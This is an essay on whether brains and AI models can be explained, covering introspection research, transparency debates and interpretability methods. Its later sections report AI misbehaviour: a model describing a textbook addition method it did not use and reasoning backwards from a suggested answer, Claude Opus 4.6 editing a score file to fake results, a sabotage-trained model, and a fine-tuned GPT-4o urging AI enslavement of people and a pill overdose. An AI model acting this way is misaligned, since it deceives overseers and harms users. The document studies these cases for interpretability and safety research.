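Lillicrap and Kording question the hope that brains, like gases, have a useful middle level of description. Temperature and pressure summarise a gas very well, even though nobody can track every molecule. They argue that this works because the molecules are interchangeable and their past soon stops affecting them. Each neuron, however, may be unique, and its connections can depend on things that happened to the animal years ago.

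This is a good argument against a short description that would do everything a brain does, but a weaker one against short explanations of particular things a brain does. Lillicrap and Kording set a high bar, since a useful middle level would have to let programmers write a good image recogniser directly, without training one. On Strevens's view, an explanation needs to include only what makes a difference to the behaviour being explained. The feeding circuit that Shiu and colleagues described explains why sugar makes a fly extend its proboscis, even though nobody could build a fly from it. Lindsay replies more modestly that it seems reasonable to expect some description of a network that is shorter than a list of all its weights, though there is no guarantee that people would find it satisfying.

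The obvious objection to the proposal is that a recipe explains how a kind of system comes about, but not what a particular system does. Thompson knew the whole recipe for his evolved circuit but still couldn't fully explain how it worked. Two products of the same recipe can also differ. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google trained image-recognising networks that were identical except for the random numbers they started from. The networks did about equally well on ordinary test photographs, but some did noticeably better than others when the team blurred the photographs or changed their contrast.

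A surgeon who is about to remove a tumour near the speech areas of someone's brain has the same problem. Knowing how brains in general learn to speak doesn't tell the surgeon which tissue this patient needs. So surgeons often wake the patient during the operation and ask them to name pictures while applying a weak current to one spot after another. The surgeons avoid cutting where the current stops the patient from speaking. George Ojemann and colleagues did this with 117 patients and found that the crucial spots were in quite different places from one person to the next. The method is a temporary version of Jonas and Kording's lesions. It helps the surgeon avoid harming the patient, though it doesn't explain how a brain produces a word.

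Lillicrap and Kording say they can't explain how a trained network classifies an image, but they claim that the recipe is what people can use, because it lets them build variants and fix training when it goes wrong. 1a3orn similarly says that people can steer a model while they train it. The recipe can also make a wiring diagram more informative. In 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network with the same wiring as the part of the fly's brain that detects motion, and trained it to detect motion in videos. Training supplied values for the properties of the neurons that nobody had measured. The network's units then behaved like the corresponding real neurons in 26 earlier studies.

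### Prediction against understanding

In the 1980s, Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues recorded from neurons in monkeys' motor cortex, a region that helps to control movement, while the monkeys reached in different directions. Each neuron had a favourite direction $\theta_0$, and its firing rate when the arm moved in direction $\theta$ was roughly

$$r = b + m\cos(\theta - \theta_0)$$

With $b = 20$ and $m = 15$, a neuron fires 35 times a second for a movement in its preferred direction, 20 times for a movement at right angles to it, and 5 times for a movement in the opposite direction. To read the monkey's movement from its brain, you add up the neurons' preferred directions, giving each a weight that depends on how fast that neuron is firing.

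Engineers have since built devices that let paralysed people move a cursor by thinking about it. Artificial neural networks often translate brain activity into movement more accurately than rules like this one, but no one can extract a rule from them. In "Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience" (2021), the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta uses this case and a similar one about vision to argue that the models in this field that predict best give scientists the least understanding, and vice versa. The cosine rule is only roughly true of real neurons, so she concludes, as Elgin does, that understanding doesn't have to be strictly true. In *The Brain Abstracted* (2024) she goes further, warning neuroscientists not to mistake their simplified models, including the idea that the brain is a computer, for the brain itself.

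Her examples do show the trade-off, but it doesn't seem to be a general rule. The fly model predicts well and also shows which neurons carry the signal. The trade-off is probably worst where the simple model leaves out many small effects, because a network can use all of them, while there are too many for a person to keep track of.

Psychologists have been having the same argument about Centaur, a model that Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025. They collected the results of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made over 10 million choices, and wrote each experiment out in plain English. Then they trained an existing language model, Meta's Llama, to predict what each person chose next. They measured its errors by

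$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the model gave to the choice the person really made. On people it had not trained on, Centaur averaged about 0.44, and the models that psychologists had designed for the particular experiments averaged about 0.56. Roughly speaking, Centaur gave a typical real choice a probability of 64 per cent, and the psychologists' models gave it 57. Centaur also kept its advantage when the team changed the story around a task or used a task of a new kind.

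The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and several colleagues replied with "Centaur: A model without a theory". Psychologists' models usually include a claim about how people decide, for instance that they give recent rewards more weight than old ones, but Centaur includes none. Bowers and his colleagues also reported that Centaur could recall strings of up to 256 digits, while most people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding found that Centaur often still predicted people's choices well without the task instructions, which suggests that it relies partly on patterns in the earlier choices.

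The digits are a problem even for someone who cares only about prediction, because no person would answer like that. They suggest that Centaur's good results may not extend far beyond experiments like those in its training data. The complaint about theory is separate, and Binz and colleagues partly agree with it, since they describe turning Centaur into a theory of the mind as future work.

They also gave an example of how this might work. In one experiment, people chose the better of two products using ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. A second language model generated the rule that people count the favourable ratings and use the most reliable expert only to break a tie. This rule predicted people's choices less well than Centaur, so the team looked at the choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the rule did not. In many of them, people had sided with the most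 reliable expert even though there was no tie. The team changed the rule so that people weigh both considerations together, and it then predicted about as well as Centaur and could still be stated in one sentence. However, choosing between two products with four ratings each is a very simple task, and it may have a short rule for the same reason that noughts and crosses does.

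## Why do people trust minds whose workings they cannot see?

People let surgeons operate on them even though neuroscientists can explain very little of how a surgeon's brain works. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar comparison to defend his company's models at a United Nations conference in Geneva in May 2024. Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, asked him whether not understanding what happens inside its models was a reason for OpenAI to stop releasing more powerful ones. Altman answered that nobody understands Thompson's brain neuron by neuron either, but that people know he can follow rules and can ask him to explain why he thinks something. The fullest record of the exchange is a machine-made transcript, Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024), and Inquirer's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI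 doesn’t understand how AI works* gives the main remark in almost the same words.

Altman had made a similar point at Davos that January, saying he expected AI systems to explain their steps in ordinary language, so that people could judge whether the steps were good without looking at each connection (Whiting, 2024). He also told Harvard Magazine (2024) that he wasn't sure understanding every artificial neuron was the right goal. But he said in Geneva that the more people understand about what happens inside the models, the better.

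The full argument is that people are right to trust each other in serious matters, even though nobody can explain a person's brain neuron by neuron, because a person can follow rules and give reasons. On this argument, AI systems can do both too, so the lack of a neuron-by-neuron explanation is not in itself a reason to hold them back.

The claim about brains is true. Experiments on models are needed to determine whether a model's account of its own reasoning has any value. The argument also includes the claim that rules and reasons are what justify trusting people, and psychologists have been testing part of that claim since the 1970s.

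### Predicting people from what they want

Altman is right that people understand each other without neuroscience. The best-known account of how they do it is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1987), which describes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, you use its materials and the laws of physics. From the design stance, you assume that it will do what it was designed to do, so you expect an alarm clock to ring at the time you set, whatever is inside. From the intentional stance, you treat it as a rational agent. You work out what it probably believes, given its situation, and what it probably wants, and you predict that it will do whatever would satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true.

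Dennett imagines a Martian who can calculate the path of every particle but has never heard of beliefs. The Martian and an ordinary person watch a woman answer the phone. She confirms that her husband will be home within the hour and is bringing his boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up a bottle of wine on the way. The person predicts that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one with a bottle. The Martian can predict this too, but only after an enormous calculation, and can't see how the person did it so easily.

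With the intentional stance, we can also answer the kind of question Woodward cares about. For example, the husband would probably have gone to another wine shop if the nearest one had been shut. Dennett applied the stance to chess computers and even thermostats, and it explains the thermostat with the lamp quite well. The device "wants" the room at 20 °C and "believes" that it is, because its beliefs come from a sensor that the lamp is warming.

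People can often meet the predictive standard for one another without knowing any mechanism. Their predictions are fairly coarse, since they usually can't tell exactly what someone will say next. They also go wrong when someone is irrational, or when an observer is mistaken about what someone wants. For example, a con man acts just like an honest man until he has the money. Asking people what they want helps only if the answer is true.

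### Do people know why they did it?

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. In one study, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

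In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later named things such as a detergent. Students who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to say "Tide", a popular American brand. Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they hardly ever gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

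Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain their own behaviour, they often rely on a theory about what usually causes such behaviour. The best evidence for this comes from a study in which 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, where a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. The researchers cut a description of the baby's messy crib from some students' copies. The cut made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who saw the description only afterwards predicted much the same effect, so reading it in the scene gave people no advantage over someone guessing.

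On this view, people's explanations are often correct, but only because the real cause is the one anybody would suspect. If you jump when a car backfires, you'll correctly say that the bang made you jump, and so will anyone standing next to you.

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong. They add that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'. In 1978, the psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson's paper never defines a mental process, and that some of the studies behind it used the wrong statistical tests. When they reanalysed one of these studies, they found clear signs that people had some access to their own mental processes.

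*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study didn't test introspection, because it asked about the causes of the shoppers' decision process rather than the process itself. Suppose a shopper chose the last pair because she thought it felt softest. She could report this truthfully without knowing that its position had made it feel softer. This is a fair defence of the shopper, but it's less reassuring for anyone who has to rely on her explanation. She might well have chosen a different pair if the researchers had rearranged the table, and no one could have learned that from what she said.

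### Defending a choice they didn't make

Nisbett and Wilson could show that some explanations in a group were wrong, but usually not which person's. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) calls their article perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but notes that no research programme was continuing its work. The Swedish team found a way to continue it using a card trick.

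In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces. For each pair, participants pointed to the face they found more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked why they had chosen it. Three times in each session, the experimenter used a hidden second card to hand over the rejected face instead.

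People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13 per cent. Including everyone who claimed afterwards to have noticed raised the figure to no more than 26 per cent. Participants had two seconds, five seconds or as long as they liked to choose. Those with unlimited time noticed more swaps, but never more than 27 per cent at the time, even when the two faces looked quite different. The Psychologist reports that Johansson believed, based on interviews after the experiment, that participants had not simply been afraid to say something was odd. The same laboratory later repeated the trick with people tasting jam and smelling tea, who noticed no more than a third of the swaps.

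Some people must have invented their explanations, such as one who had picked the blonde but said they preferred dark hair. Other explanations could only have been about the original choice. One person looked at a photograph of an unsmiling woman and said that she had smiled. Independent raters found no difference between explanations of swapped and unswapped choices in how confident, detailed or emotional they were.

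Johansson's experiment shows that an invented explanation can sound just like a genuine one. Altman proposed at Davos that people should listen to an explanation and decide whether it sounds reasonable. A listener who did that in Johansson's laboratory would have accepted many explanations of choices the participants had not made. The experiment doesn't show that people are usually wrong about their reasons, though. Choosing between two strangers' faces hardly matters, and most people would notice a switch in a more important choice, such as which house to buy.

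### What people can report

Introspection works better for some things than others. In 1980 the psychologist Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can accurately report what they are attending to while they do a task. Someone who multiplies 24 by 36 in their head can say aloud "six fours are twenty-four, carry the two", and a researcher can check these steps against the person's mistakes and pauses. But the person can't say how they remembered that six fours are twenty-four. The psychologist George Miller, whom Nisbett and Wilson quote, made the same point about remembering your mother's maiden name, which just comes to you.

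People may also know more about their ordinary choices than the stocking study suggests. Adam Morris and colleagues had people choose between options that differed in several respects, then say how much each respect had influenced their choices. The answers agreed fairly well with the weights the researchers inferred from the choices.

People are even better at saying what they're going to do. If a friend tells you she'll be at the station at eight, she can make it true by turning up. Much of what people need from one another is this kind of commitment, which they can keep without knowing the hidden causes of their own behaviour.

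Even a doubtful explanation can be useful if other people test it. Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, and Simon Myers, a professor of mathematical genomics, accept in an article for Warwick Business School that people constantly make up reasons after the fact. They think people get along anyway by questioning each other, asking what would happen if things were different, and noticing contradictions. If a manager says she turned you down for lack of experience, you can ask why she hired someone with less. She may have invented the reason, but now she has to defend it or change what she does. Chater and Myers admit that a sufficiently capable person or machine could pass every such test and still be deceiving you.

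Sometimes researchers can test people's reasons without asking for them. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 made-up CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago, randomly assigning each a name typical of either white or black Americans. The CVs with white-sounding names got about 50 per cent more callbacks. Presumably few employers would have said the name mattered, and some may not have known it did.

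### Trust that doesn't depend on explanations

People trust strangers mostly because of what they know about people in general. You can guess that a stranger feels pain, gets tired and doesn't want to die, because you are the same kind of animal. People have also had thousands of years to learn that drink, greed, jealousy and lack of sleep make others unreliable, which is why airlines limit pilots' hours and banks often require two signatures for a large payment. This knowledge doesn't depend on people explaining themselves accurately, though Chater and Myers point out that shared biology also gives people some reason to believe one another's explanations.

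One person can usually do only so much harm, and different people tend to make different mistakes. Suppose that each of 1,000 doctors independently has a 1 per cent chance of believing something dangerous about a drug. About ten of them will believe it, and it's next to impossible that more than 40 will. If a single program advises all 1,000 doctors instead, and has the same 1 per cent chance of the same error, the average number of doctors who get bad advice is still ten. But the average now comes from a 99 per cent chance that nobody gets bad advice and a 1 per cent chance that everybody does. (Real doctors read the same textbooks, so their mistakes aren't completely independent either.)

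Reputation depends on what someone has done, and only requires witnesses to report that truthfully. Punishment works if people want to avoid it. Intent does matter in law, since killing someone on purpose is a worse crime than killing them by accident, but juries don't have to take a defendant's word about what he intended. They can consider other evidence, such as whether he bought poison the day before.

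Altman's argument therefore rests too much on explanation, which is one of the weaker reasons for trusting people. Many of the stronger reasons don't apply to AI, or don't apply yet. AI systems don't share human biology, and people have known them for only a few years. In the same interview, according to Digital Watch, Altman said he thinks of AI as "an alien intelligence" and tries not to assume it is like a person. This is probably sensible, but it makes the comparison with Thompson's brain less useful.

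Salvaggio (2025), in *The Black Box Myth*, partly agrees with Altman but raises a more practical problem with his point about rules, which is that people outside the industry don't know which rules the models are following. A patient can look up the code of conduct that doctors have to follow, but AI companies often don't publish the standing instructions they give their models or say what data they trained them on. They could do both without any progress in interpretability.

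### Is there a double standard?

If people can't see into each other's minds, it may be unfair to demand that they see into a machine's. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues make this argument about decisions such as who gets bail or a loan in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). They were responding to proposals like one from a House of Lords committee, which said in 2018 that nobody should use an AI system that substantially affects someone's life unless it could fully explain its decisions.

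Zerilli and colleagues argue that an algorithm should give the same kind of reasons that human decision-makers give, and that in general nobody should demand more. A judge gives reasons for a sentence but can't describe the mental process that gave one factor more weight than another. Appeal courts rarely overturn a judge's opinion of whether a witness was believable. The reasons judges give are useful because they justify the decision in terms of beliefs and aims, which is how the intentional stance describes people. Similarly, a car insurer's program could tell a driver which factors counted against her, or that she would have got the cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10 per cent of her driving at night. The transparency required should depend on what is at stake, not on whether the decision-maker is a person.

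They allow one main exception. If AI becomes much more accurate and less biased than people, they think stricter rules for it would probably be justified. They reject the objection that people can be punished and machines can't. They argue that people need the threat of punishment only to counter bad motives, which machines don't have. That argument is reasonable for a program that sets insurance prices, but less convincing for a system that may have picked up tendencies in training that its makers didn't intend.

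Some evidence suggests that people apply a double standard, and for a poor reason. In experiments by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, people demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. According to Young (2022), the team's explanation is that people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. This looks like another case of the illusion that Rozenblit and Keil found with zips. However, the standard may still be worth keeping, even if people hold it for a bad reason.

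In 2022, the philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended a double standard that asks for more transparency from algorithms than from people. They start from the principle that important decisions should be as transparent as they can reasonably be made, which Zerilli and colleagues also seem to accept. They argue that it's often easier to find out how an algorithm works than how a brain does, and much easier to change it. People are also more responsible for how algorithms are designed than for how brains are. So, they conclude, people should ask for more transparency from algorithms unless there is a good reason not to.

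In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and an automatic system kept pushing it down. From the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. That description doesn't help an engineer, who needs to know that the system relied on a single sensor. The crash shows that the kind of reasons a judge gives aren't always enough. But the system was ordinary software, so investigators could find out exactly what it did, which nobody can yet do for a large trained network.

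Günther and Kasirzadeh's other argument is about such networks. A network that recognises dogs may rely on a complicated combination of pixel values that doesn't correspond to anything people have a word for. There is then no belief to attribute to it, and a simplified explanation that mentions ears and tails may not match what the network computes. They say that people then have to fall back on explaining the network's design. But people mostly know only its architecture, training procedure and weights, and these don't explain why the network identified a dog in a particular picture. The argument is therefore a good reason to distrust the simplified explanation, but it doesn't provide a better explanation.

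Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants for the sake of argument that AI is as transparent as people are, but objects that the hidden processes are different. Those in human brains evolved slowly, are much the same in everyone, and don't lead anybody to turn the universe into paper clips (a standard example of an AI that pursues a badly chosen goal). Those in AI systems vary from one system to the next, change quickly, and could produce new kinds of discrimination that people don't know to look for. Hill adds that if new kinds of human beings varied and changed as much as AI systems do, and might care as little about the rest of us, we shouldn't let them make our decisions either.

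This is the best reply to Zerilli and colleagues, because it holds people and machines to the same standard. Hill is too generous in calling human thought processes safe, given how much people have harmed each other, but people do know roughly what to guard against. But his argument doesn't show that transparency is the only solution. If the problem is that AI systems are unfamiliar, years of experience with one unchanging system would also help, but companies tend to replace their models long before anyone has that much experience with them.

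## What can be explained, predicted and changed in a trained AI?

Researchers can experiment on a model in ways nobody can on a colleague, so they don't have to wait for years of experience with it. They can run it on the same input thousands of times, record every number in a forward pass, and change any of those numbers to see what happens. They have explained a fair number of particular outputs this way, but no large model as a whole.

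### Tracing a computation

Many neurons (the units that make up a layer) respond to several unrelated things, so studying them one at a time rarely explains much. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) attributes this overlap to a limited number of neurons having to represent a much larger number of concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity, usually spread over many neurons, that correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas.

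Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used features to trace how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at particular outputs. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, sets out the method. The team first trained a second network, the replacement model, to imitate the original's neurons with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. They labelled features by looking at the passages of text that activated them. For a given prompt, they could then break down the input to any feature $t$ into contributions from earlier ones:

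$$\text{input}_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is how active feature $s$ is on this prompt, and $w_{s \to t}$ is how strongly $s$ connects to $t$. An attribution graph shows the largest contributions, from the words of the prompt to the output. Even a pruned graph is hard to read, so the team grouped related features by hand and labeled each group. The result closely matches what 1a3orn asked for in 2023, a small labeled graph that a person can read.

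The sum is only this simple because of two shortcuts. The method copies the attention pattern from the original run and doesn't explain attention, the part of the model that moves information from one word to another. The team also adds back any difference between the replacement model's activity and the original's as an error term that nobody can interpret. An attribution graph is therefore a hypothesis about the original model, and the team tested their hypotheses by changing features in the original.

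For example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The graph also shows a shortcut that links Dallas directly to Austin. When the team suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, the output changed to "Sacramento". This is the kind of intervention Woodward asks for, and the result would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised a sentence about Dallas.

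Some of these tests are weaker than they look because the procedure holds the earlier layers fixed, which guarantees that certain effects inside the model will match the graph's predictions. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's output, which the procedure doesn't guarantee.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Children learn to add the units, carry the one, and then add the tens. Claude 3.5 Haiku does something else. One group of features deals with rough sizes: "something near 36 plus something near 60" activates "the sum is near 92". Another group deals only with last digits, so that "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" together activate "the sum ends in 5". The two results then combine. In school arithmetic, which is tidier than the features themselves, the sum $s$ has to satisfy

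$$s \equiv 5 \pmod{10} \quad\text{and}\quad |s - 92| < 5$$

and the only such number is 95. The rough estimate is three too low, but it only needs to be good enough to pick out the right number ending in 5.

The team then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the team traced the computation on this longer prompt and found the same features as before, so the model had described the textbook method and used another. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and separately learned to add as training adjusted its weights until the sums came out right. Nisbett and Wilson thought people often do much the same when they explain their choices.

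In a more worrying case, the team gave the model a calculation it couldn't do, whose last step was multiplying by five, and suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote out its working and gave 0.8 as the intermediate result. The graph showed that it had got this number by working backwards from the suggested answer.

The last-digit features also appear in text with no obvious connection to addition. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the "6 plus 9" feature helps the model predict the year, because the journal's volumes count from 1959 and 1959 + 36 is 1995. Replacing this feature with the one for "9 plus 9" changed the prediction to 1998, which is good evidence that the label is right and that one small mechanism does the same job in quite different texts.

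The method has also begun to explain how a model writes poems. Gyges's point about the bees was that nobody can say which parameters produce a line of verse. Lindsey and colleagues studied a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line, and when the team suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They found such planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

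The team says that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a rough judgement rather than a measured success rate, and the published examples come from that quarter. Even in those cases, they say, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They add that a faithful description of its mechanisms would apparently require an overwhelmingly large graph. This gives some support to Gyges's guess that an advanced network has no short explanation, but particular things the network does, such as adding 36 and 59, may still have short explanations.

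### Words that don't appear in the output

In July 2026 another Anthropic team published a method that is simpler to use. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the concepts that a model is in a position to put into words, whether or not it does so. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

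where $h_\ell$ is the list of numbers that the model holds for a word at that layer, and $h_{\text{final}}$ is the list from which it works out the next token, either at that word or at a later one. The derivative says how a small change in the first list would change the second. The team averaged it over a thousand prompts, which keeps a pattern's general tendency to bring out a certain word and drops effects peculiar to one text. Applying $J_\ell$ to the activity at any point gives every token a score, and the highest-scoring tokens form a short list that anyone can read. The team calls this tool the Jacobian lens, and the patterns it picks out the J-space.

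Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the example prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". A pattern for "spider" appears partway through the computation, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the team replaced this pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. In another test, they replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China", and the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency all changed to match, so four different computations must have used the same pattern.

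The J-space never accounts for more than a tenth of the variation in a model's activity, and much of what the model does doesn't depend on it. When the team removed the J-space's most active contents, the model still wrote fluently and picked facts out of passages about as well as before, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. The team also swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while a model read a Spanish passage. The model then identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but when asked to continue the passage, it did so in good Spanish.

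These experiments bear on Altman's argument that people can ask a model to explain itself. In one, the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, they could read "soccer" with the lens. When they swapped it for "rugby", the model reported rugby. In a larger test, they split each concept's pattern into the part inside the J-space, which carried only 6 or 7 per cent of the pattern's variance, and the rest. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest.

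Some of this is true by construction, since the team chose the patterns for their effect on future words. The spider and France results aren't, because the definition doesn't require a model to reason with the same patterns it reports. These results and the addition example suggest that a model's account of its reasoning is somewhat informative about steps that pass through the J-space, but very little about well-practised ones like adding two-digit numbers. This is only a likely reading, because the two studies used different models. People's accounts of how they do mental arithmetic are similarly limited. A model's account also doesn't show which kind of step it describes.

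Anthropic has also used the lens to look for misbehaviour. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, it asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and the model edited the score file instead. While the model was writing the false values, "manipulation" was active in the J-space. In a model that researchers had trained to sabotage code, words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared even on ordinary requests, but they didn't appear in the unmodified model. That comparison makes the second result more convincing. A single word like "manipulation" is easy to overinterpret, since it might reflect what the text is about and not what the model is going to do. The lens also works only for concepts that correspond to a single token. Anthropic released the code, so other people can check the method, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* sets out to reproduce a small example on an open model.

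### Google DeepMind changes course

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had shifted its focus from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems that matter directly for making advanced AI safe.

The team gives AI's rapid progress and the mixed record of interpretability research as reasons for its new approach, but thinks the strongest argument is that the approach looks useful. That mixed record includes the team's own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. These networks break a model's activity down into features, much as Anthropic's replacement model does. The team judged them mostly by how accurately they could rebuild the original activity from a few features. Accuracy kept improving, but nobody knew how accurate the reconstruction had to be for the features to be useful. The team learned more from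 tests on practical tasks. It had expected a detector built from readable features to work better than an ordinary one on data unlike its training data, but this turned out to be largely false. Autoencoders also did badly at removing unwanted knowledge from a model. The team now starts with a task on which it can measure success, and uses the simplest method that works. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites a case at Anthropic in which adding or subtracting a single pattern of activity worked better than more elaborate methods.

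Nanda still has fairly high hopes for the field. According to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, detecting 90 per cent of the concepts a model is using 90 per cent of the time should help people manage, if imperfectly, as long as they also use other safeguards.

One critic of the change replied that important discoveries rarely come from people who can say in advance how they will be used, and that Newton couldn't have done so. This worry is reasonable for the field as a whole, but less so for a single team. In this report's terms, the team now aims for the safe-intervention standard instead of the mechanistic one. It doesn't claim that large models can't be explained, and says it can't rule out that the more ambitious work will eventually succeed.

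### What companies can predict before training

Companies can forecast one thing about a new model very well, which is its loss, the average error in predicting the next token. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted their results with the formula

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. People call this a scaling law. With the team's constants, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens should reach a loss of about 1.94. Ten times as much of both should bring it down to 1.81, and no amount of either could take it below $E$, which is 1.69. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues later found mistakes in some of the constants, but the formula kept its shape. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's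 final loss from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

Scaling laws are a bit like the Babylonian rules for eclipses in that people found both by fitting records. Scaling laws work well as long as companies keep building models in much the same way.

It's much harder to predict what a model with a loss of 1.81 will be able to do that a model with a loss of 1.94 can't. Part of the difficulty is that an ability can seem to appear suddenly even when the model has been improving steadily. Suppose a task requires ten correct tokens in a row, and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others, so that it completes the task with probability $p^{10}$. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and then to 0.95, the success rate rises from 0.1 per cent to 11 and then to 60. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of the reported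 sudden abilities came from all-or-nothing scoring of this kind.

That makes some abilities predictable, if someone picks the task in advance and measures $p$ on small models. OpenAI did this successfully for a set of programming problems before it trained GPT-4. But its GPT-4 report also describes a task in which the model judges whether someone was right to make a bet, based on the odds rather than the outcome. Earlier models had been getting worse at this as they got larger, but GPT-4 was suddenly very good at it, so extending the trend would have given the wrong prediction.

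Failures are harder still, because nobody measures a failure they haven't thought of. In 2024 people noticed that many models said 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. If Anyone Builds It describes how the research lab Transluce investigated this mistake in a small open model. The lab had recorded which texts most strongly activated each part of the model. On the word "bigger", some of the most active parts were ones the lab had linked to the September 11 attacks, dates, or Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. Suppressing these parts made the model answer correctly. This is a good answer to Byrnes's question, "why did it do that?", but it came only after the public had found the mistake.

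### Four predictions from 2023

1a3orn's four predictions are a useful test because they rely on knowledge of how training works and don't require explaining a forward pass.

The first was that a language model would need chess data to play chess well. This has held up, as far as anyone can tell. OpenAI mentioned in a 2023 paper that GPT-4's training data included chess games, but only those between players rated 1800 or higher. When the blogger Dynomight tested a range of models against a chess program in 2024, nearly all played terribly. The exception was an older OpenAI model, which played quite well. Newer models that reason at length before moving play better, but companies seldom publish how much chess data they trained on, so outsiders can't test this cleanly.

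The second was that good agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with software tools, would need training data from agents. Companies have behaved as if this were true. Moonshot AI's 2025 report on its model Kimi K2 describes practice tasks built around more than 20,000 invented tools. Practice clearly helps, but that doesn't prove it's necessary, and models could already do simple agent tasks before companies trained them heavily for such work.

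I think the third prediction, that a strong agent could score poorly on tests of knowledge, was half right, because the result depends on the test. According to OpenAI's own figures, gpt-oss-20b, a small model released in August 2025, could fix about 61 per cent of the bugs in a widely used set of real software problems. It answered only about 7 per cent of questions correctly on a test of obscure facts, which fits the prediction. But it scored 85 per cent on an older multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, which counts against it. This prediction was also the easiest to get right, because it required only that such an agent be possible.

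The fourth prediction was that training would remain the main way to add behaviour to a model, and it has. Researchers can now switch features on and off, but they mostly do this to study models. The main alternative to training is prompting. A company can get new behaviour from a model by giving it written instructions, though this depends on the model's earlier training to follow them.

This good record supports 1a3orn's view that people can predict a lot about a model from its training data. But all four predictions are about what a model will be good at, and none covers what else it might learn during training.

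### What else did the training change?

In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported a result that hardly anyone would have predicted. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which someone asks for help with code and receives code with an undisclosed security hole. On eight open-ended questions about other things, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. The retrained model wrote that AIs should enslave people, and it suggested that a bored user take a large dose of sleeping pills. The team called this emergent misalignment.

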